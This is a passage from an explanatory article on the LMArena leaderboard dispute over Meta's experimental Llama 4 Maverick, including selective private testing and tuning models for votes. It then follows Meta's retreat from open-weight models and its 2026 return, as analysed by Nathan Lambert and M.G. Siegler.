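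The size of this gain in points depends on the number of votes. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, σ is roughly 6 points, so the best of 27 would gain about 13. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. The arithmetic supports this. If the chosen model collects another 3,000 votes after release, the votes it was chosen on make up only half the total, and the expected gain falls by half.

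Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for their simulation. The gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread between versions (σ) arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the size of the gain. The objection is sound. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a σ of about 65 points, far more than luck alone produces after thousands of votes.

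"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test on the real leaderboard. The researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, around 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can hide the lower score can still benefit from noise by publishing only the higher one. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins just overlap here too, so the test can't show how much of the gap was real.

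Real differences between versions matter more than luck in Meta's case. Its 27 versions were presumably not identical, and a company that picks the one voters like best keeps that advantage even as more votes come in. LMArena defended this practice, arguing that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. The experimental Maverick doesn't fit that defence well, because voters preferred it by a wide margin while Lambert thought the version they ranked 32nd was smarter.

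Nobody outside Meta has shown that the experimental Maverick scored highest among the 27 variants, because the authors had no access to the private scores. In the abstract of its NeurIPS version, *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one provider testing 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". This wording is imprecise, since Meta never released the model that reached second place.

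LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy" that favoured large companies. It wrote that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. The 2024 rules describe anonymous tests with private results, but they do not mention that a company may test several versions of one model at once, which was the practice in dispute. In its first reply on X, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that this reply did not address the point he found most interesting, that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

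Part of the dispute was over what counts as an open model. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its leaderboard activity, not the 8.8% it thought the paper claimed. But Singh and colleagues, like Lambert, distinguished fully open-source models from open-weight models such as Llama. They put the first group at 8.9% of the data and the second at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. OpenAI alone had received an estimated 20.4% of the data, and Google 19.2%.

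### What tuning for votes can do to a model

Lambert objected to more than this one score. He had seen many open models that did well on Chatbot Arena "while destroying the model's performance on important skills like math or code". The kind of post-training Meta described for Llama 2 pushes a model towards whatever people reward. Someone comparing two answers can see at once which is friendlier or better laid out, but checking a proof or running a program takes work. If voters favour charm, a model trained to win their votes may become more charming without becoming more accurate. It may also become less accurate if the training changes how it approaches hard problems.

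Meta described a related conflict in its announcement, calling the balance between image input, reasoning and conversation the biggest challenge in Maverick's post-training. It had found that too much fine-tuning on examples and preferences before reinforcement learning could limit what the model tried and lower its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta therefore removed the fine-tuning data that other Llama models had labeled easy, which was more than half of the total, and used only a light round of preference training at the end.

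Singh and colleagues measured part of the effect. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on training sets of equal size, with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the leaderboard. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
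|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena pointed out that the test used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge rather than the live leaderboard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. But 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from visitors in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a company with plenty of recent data can partly predict what visitors will ask.

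The experiment only partly supports Lambert. It shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without getting better in general. But the fall on MMLU was small, and smaller at 70% than at 30%, which is far from "destroying" anything. MMLU is also not mainly a test of mathematics or code. The experimental Maverick would have been a better test, but without its weights outside researchers could not measure how much its tuning had harmed its other abilities.

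### The rules since then

LMArena, now called Arena, has changed several of its rules. By mid-2025 it had added a sentence to its *Chatbot Arena Policy* stating that all providers may test multiple versions before release. It also promised that from July 2025 it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that others could reproduce the scores. In its reply to the paper, it had promised to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, but it adopted a broader rule. Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has tagged the score of any model that was anonymous before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score.

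The policy change most relevant to the Maverick case is in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026. A company that wants a leaderboard score shortly before a public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every version a company tests and to limit how many it can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. A company may still test as many private versions as Arena has room for and see the results, and Arena doesn't publish the scores of versions the company decides not to release.

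## Why did Lambert doubt that Meta would stay open, and what did its retreat and return mean?

A year before Llama 4 came out, Lambert explained why Meta gave its models away and what might make it stop. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and in 2024 it sold no access to its language models. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Meta used AI as a tool and did not depend on selling it, so it could follow an old strategy called commoditising the complement. A complement is something people use together with a company's main product, and the company gains when the complement gets cheaper. Meta needs language models to run its apps, while OpenAI sells them. A free Llama limited what OpenAI could charge and cost Meta no sales. Meta could also adopt any improvements that outsiders found.

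Llama 3.1's weights were free, but hosted access was not cheap when the model was released. Hosts charged $3 to $9 per million input tokens for the 405-billion-parameter version, compared with $5 for GPT-4o. Lambert expected self-hosting to cost much less.

Lambert also rejected Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama with Unix and its descendants. Thousands of programmers can each contribute small fixes to an operating system, but nobody can improve a model by sending Meta a few better parameters. One organisation has to plan and pay for the whole training run, and it can't use outsiders' discoveries until the next one. Users can also leave easily. Lambert wrote that Meta could keep its position only by training better models, "an expensive process with little user lock-in". He thought Hugging Face had a much firmer hold on developers, and that Nvidia could more easily buy Hugging Face and train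 its own models than Meta could come to own the whole set of tools.

Each release put pressure on competitors even if Meta did not keep its users, but only while the latest model was competitive, so Meta would have to keep paying for new ones. In April 2024 Lambert guessed in Interconnects that Llama 3 had cost about $100 million to train and that Llama 4 could cost closer to a billion. Only large technology companies could afford that, and they answer to shareholders. He called it the healthiest moment open models had ever had, "and probably the healthiest it will be". In July he added that a bill of $1 billion or more "starts to shift the shareholders". Pushing down a rival's prices does not show up as income in Meta's accounts, so the strategy gets harder to defend as the cost rises.

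### Sixteen months without an open successor

In June 2025, two months after releasing Llama 4, Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new "superintelligence" lab. The technology writer M.G. Siegler put the price of bringing in Wang and the investor Nat Friedman at $15 billion, about 150 times Lambert's estimate for training Llama 3. Meta was still willing to spend on AI, so cost alone does not explain its later retreat from openness.

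In July the New York Times reported that senior members of the laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. Siegler's *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that "our position on open source AI is unchanged" and that the company would keep releasing leading open models alongside closed ones. Later that month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* contrasted this with his 2024 forecast that Llama would soon lead the industry. According to *America needs its own DeepSeek* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Lambert, he put the chance that Meta would again become America's champion of open models at roughly even, leaning against.

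Meta never released Behemoth. On 8 April 2026, the company launched Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, without releasing the weights. Siegler noted that it was closed "to start, at least". Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, followed in July, and developers could buy access at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. TheSequence's *Spark, Compute, and the Two Metas* (2026) described it as the first Meta model with a price.

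With that price, a premise of Lambert's 2024 analysis no longer held, because Meta now had sales to lose and anyone who could download its best model could compete with Meta. The spokesperson's promise had referred to a mix of open and closed models, so a closed Muse Spark did not break it. But Meta released no open successor to Llama 4 until August 2026.

### Was openness the mistake?

Siegler thought in mid-2025 that Meta might be right to close its models. Zuckerberg had said that outsiders building on Llama would help it overtake its competitors, but this had not happened. Meta had reportedly asked partners to share the cost, but none would pay for something they could get for free. Many of the people who built Llama had left despite Meta's openness. Rivals could also use Llama to improve their own models, "as DeepSeek may have done". Siegler expected Meta to keep its newest models closed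 and to open older or smaller ones.

Siegler's point about DeepSeek is his weakest, and he offered it only as a possibility. The best-documented transfer went in the other direction, when DeepSeek trained versions of Llama and Qwen on the outputs of its R1 model and published them. His other points are close to Lambert's. Both men saw that Meta paid for the training while others could benefit and then leave. But Siegler asked whether openness had helped Meta win, while Lambert cared mainly about what researchers and smaller companies would build on if Meta stopped.

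### What Lambert proposed instead

On 4 July 2025, before the reports about Behemoth, Lambert launched what he called the American DeepSeek Project. According to *Nathan Lambert's ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models* (Price, 2025), he wanted a fully open-source model within two years that matched the best publicly available models of the day. A month later he renamed the project ATOM, for American Truly Open Models.

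Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* proposed that the United States maintain at least one laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading processors. The laboratory would build frontier models, which then meant mixture-of-experts models of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, and a family of smaller ones. Ideally it would also publish the training data, code and intermediate versions. Lambert argued that closed companies concentrate on their next model, while academics pursue ideas that may take five or ten years to produce results and need models they can examine in detail. Much of the research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique his own team had named, already used Alibaba's Qwen. A later version on The ATOM Project's website calls for "multiple labs".

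Lambert was kinder to Meta here than he had been in April. He wrote that China had five excellent open laboratories and America had one, and that the problem was "running a solo athlete against a team" rather than Llama 4's failure to be the best. It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?* lists OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, among the supporters.

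Americans can download Qwen as easily as Llama, but Lambert mentioned worries about hidden backdoors, insecure code and censored answers, which had slowed adoption in some sectors. Meta's retreat suggests a better reason to want American models, since a country relying on one foreign company's releases has no say in whether they continue. Lambert launched the project in a personal capacity, but his employer, Ai2, was building the kind of model he wanted someone to fund.

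### How far Llama fell

Lambert and Brand (2026) measured the change in *The ATOM Report*, using about 1,500 open models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, against 476 million for Llama. Llama's share of new derivatives, which are models that developers label as adapted from someone else's, fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, when Qwen's share reached 69%.

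Download counts are a crude measure of use, because automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a company that copies a model to its own servers may be counted only once, however much it uses the model. Lambert and Brand therefore also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models. Meta's share of the tokens processed by open models there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model was among them.

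Developers had begun to leave Llama before Meta withdrew, so Meta's withdrawal does not fully explain the rise of Chinese models. Llama's share of derivatives peaked eight months before Llama 4, and Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, when Meta was still publishing new Llama models every few months.

In May 2026 the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model of its size, with 152 million downloads, and the 70B version led its size class too. Neither Llama 4 Scout nor Llama 4 Maverick was among the ten most downloaded models of its size. This supports Lambert's complaint that Llama 4 did not suit the people who had made Llama popular, though its reputation after the leaderboard dispute may also have reduced its downloads.

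In February 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that all the open models people discussed came from China, whereas previously they had almost always been Llamas.

### Who has a reason to pay?

In March 2026 Lambert returned to the question of money in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. He now thought that very few businesses had a financial reason to build open models, and that commoditising complements was hard to sustain when it cost billions. He again cited Google's free Android and Chrome, which had protected its search business. The investor Bill Gurley had explained in 2011 that this worked because another copy of the software cost Google nothing. Lambert saw no equivalent in AI yet. In an episode of the *Interconnects* podcast that month, he told the policy writer Dean Ball that "no one's ever commoditized their complements with something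 that costs a trillion dollars". A trillion dollars is far more than any single model costs, so he was probably referring to the industry's spending on data centres, which he brought up in the same answer.

Lambert expected companies other than Nvidia to become less open. Nvidia sells processors for training and running models, so it gains customers when more companies build on open models.

In the essay, Lambert also changed what he wanted open models to do. They had stayed 6 to 18 months behind the best closed models, and he thought the gap was more likely to grow than shrink, because closed companies design the model together with its tools and interface and were moving into fields such as law and health care, where the useful data is not on the public web. He urged open developers to build small models that do one to three tasks extremely well, perhaps ten times faster and a hundred times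 cheaper than a frontier model, so that frontier models could use them as tools. This is a more modest aim than that of the ATOM Project, which had called for models "at the frontier of performance" as well as small ones.

In July 2026, Lambert still saw Nvidia as the best American hope and thought that Meta and Microsoft were holding back for business reasons, according to an interview summary in *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

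### Meta comes back

Meta soon proved him wrong. On 10 August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), and promised those of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks" (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Zuckerberg published an accompanying essay of more than 6,000 words. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he criticised American "restrictions" for benefiting foreign laboratories.

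Lambert explained the decision with his old theory. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, he wrote that open weights for Muse Spark 1.2 would severely slow the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling tokens. He thought Nvidia wanted many companies to train their own models, while Meta was "strategically flooding the zone with tokens".

Siegler, too, had changed his mind, and wrote in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* that leaving openness behind "may have been a mistake". Chinese models had come close enough to the frontier, at a fraction of the price, to tempt American companies, and no leading American laboratory was offering an open alternative of that quality. But he doubted that Meta would be talking about openness if it were in the lead, and guessed that its next frontier model would stay closed.

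The larger release, Muse Spark Open, took nine weeks and came out on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token, and a context window of a million tokens. A few days earlier, Meta had launched its best models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, without releasing their weights. Lambert thought Muse Spark Open was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training, although version 1.3 was already out. Meta had thus settled on the arrangement Siegler predicted in 2025.

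Meta advertised that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model fits if each parameter takes 8 bits, for a total of 816 gigabytes. The machines have to read about 42 gigabytes for each new token. With Apple's memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes a second, they can generate at most about 29 tokens a second if the two take turns, and twice as many if they share the work perfectly. That is usable, but the Muse range has no model between 30 billion and 816 billion parameters, such as the old Llama 70B.

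### Behind, but good enough

Lambert agreed with the title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two days after the release, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Excluding it and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one. He judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had "in many ways" shrunk by roughly half.

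Lambert placed the model above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot had released those last two in August and July, so Meta still trailed models that were two to three months old. He thought this was "good enough" because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

His own data partly support that. Lambert and Brand score a model by dividing its downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after six months, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 stayed below 1. But GLM-5, which is also Chinese, reached about 20 after its first month, so a model can score that high without an American name.

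Lambert thought the licence was the factor most likely to hold the model back. It requires products to display "Built with Muse", though he said almost no one had obeyed similar rules from Meta and Moonshot. Users must also accept Meta's list of permitted uses. The conditions cover the model's outputs too, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely use them to train another model, which Meta had allowed with Llama 3.1.

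The revenue threshold is new, and Lambert has described it in two ways. In his post, he wrote that companies deploying the model need a separate licence if their entire business earns more than $20 million a month. In his Harvard lecture five days later, he said the threshold was $20 million "for inference services", meaning it applies to companies that sell access to running models. A retailer with sales of $300 million a year that wants the model in its shopping app would need Meta's permission under the first reading but not the second. The first reading would also cover many more companies than Llama's limit on monthly users did. In its announcement, Meta mentions only "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free".

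Lambert explained that developers set such thresholds to share in the revenue of companies that resell their models. For Meta, the threshold also eases the conflict that began when it started charging for Muse Spark, because a large host cannot take the weights and undercut Meta. He expected many smaller users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst cases. He conceded that licences had not yet been the deciding factor in which models people adopted, but called complicated terms "an unnecessary strategic risk" for a company trying to win developers back. The licence does allow internal research and applications.

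### Overtaken within weeks

Meta led American open models only briefly. On 5 November Thinking Machines, an American start-up, announced Inkling 2 Small, which Lambert soon called the best Western open model in a while, though far behind Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model of about a trillion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put its score on Artificial Analysis's index at about 38, above Inkling 2 Small, "the previous top US open model". He put Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s. American open models were therefore still catching up with the Chinese ones, but the best American models no longer came from Meta.

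The model was a surprise because Amazon had shut its advanced AI laboratory in July. Lambert attributed it to a familiar motive. Amazon rents out computing and designs its own chips, so it gains if models are cheap.

Lambert (2026) was less sure that cheap models were coming. In his November essay *Open-source AI without Jensen*, he pointed out that processors were so scarce that the companies hosting open models had little need to compete on price. If those companies charge high margins, free weights do less harm to OpenAI and Anthropic than the theory of commoditised complements suggests. He wrote the essay in response to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lambert had counted on Nvidia more than on Meta, and he now expected much of Nvidia's funding for open models to end.

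Lambert concluded that the only lasting solution was an American laboratory that builds open models at the true frontier, much as he had argued in 2025. The ATOM Project had asked above all for processors, but he now agreed with the analyst Dylan Patel that the obstacle was a shortage of talented people, most of whom work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Amazon released Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence too, and in December Lambert said he did not know whether such licences were earning the models' owners anything, a question he considered crucial to whether the arrangement would last.
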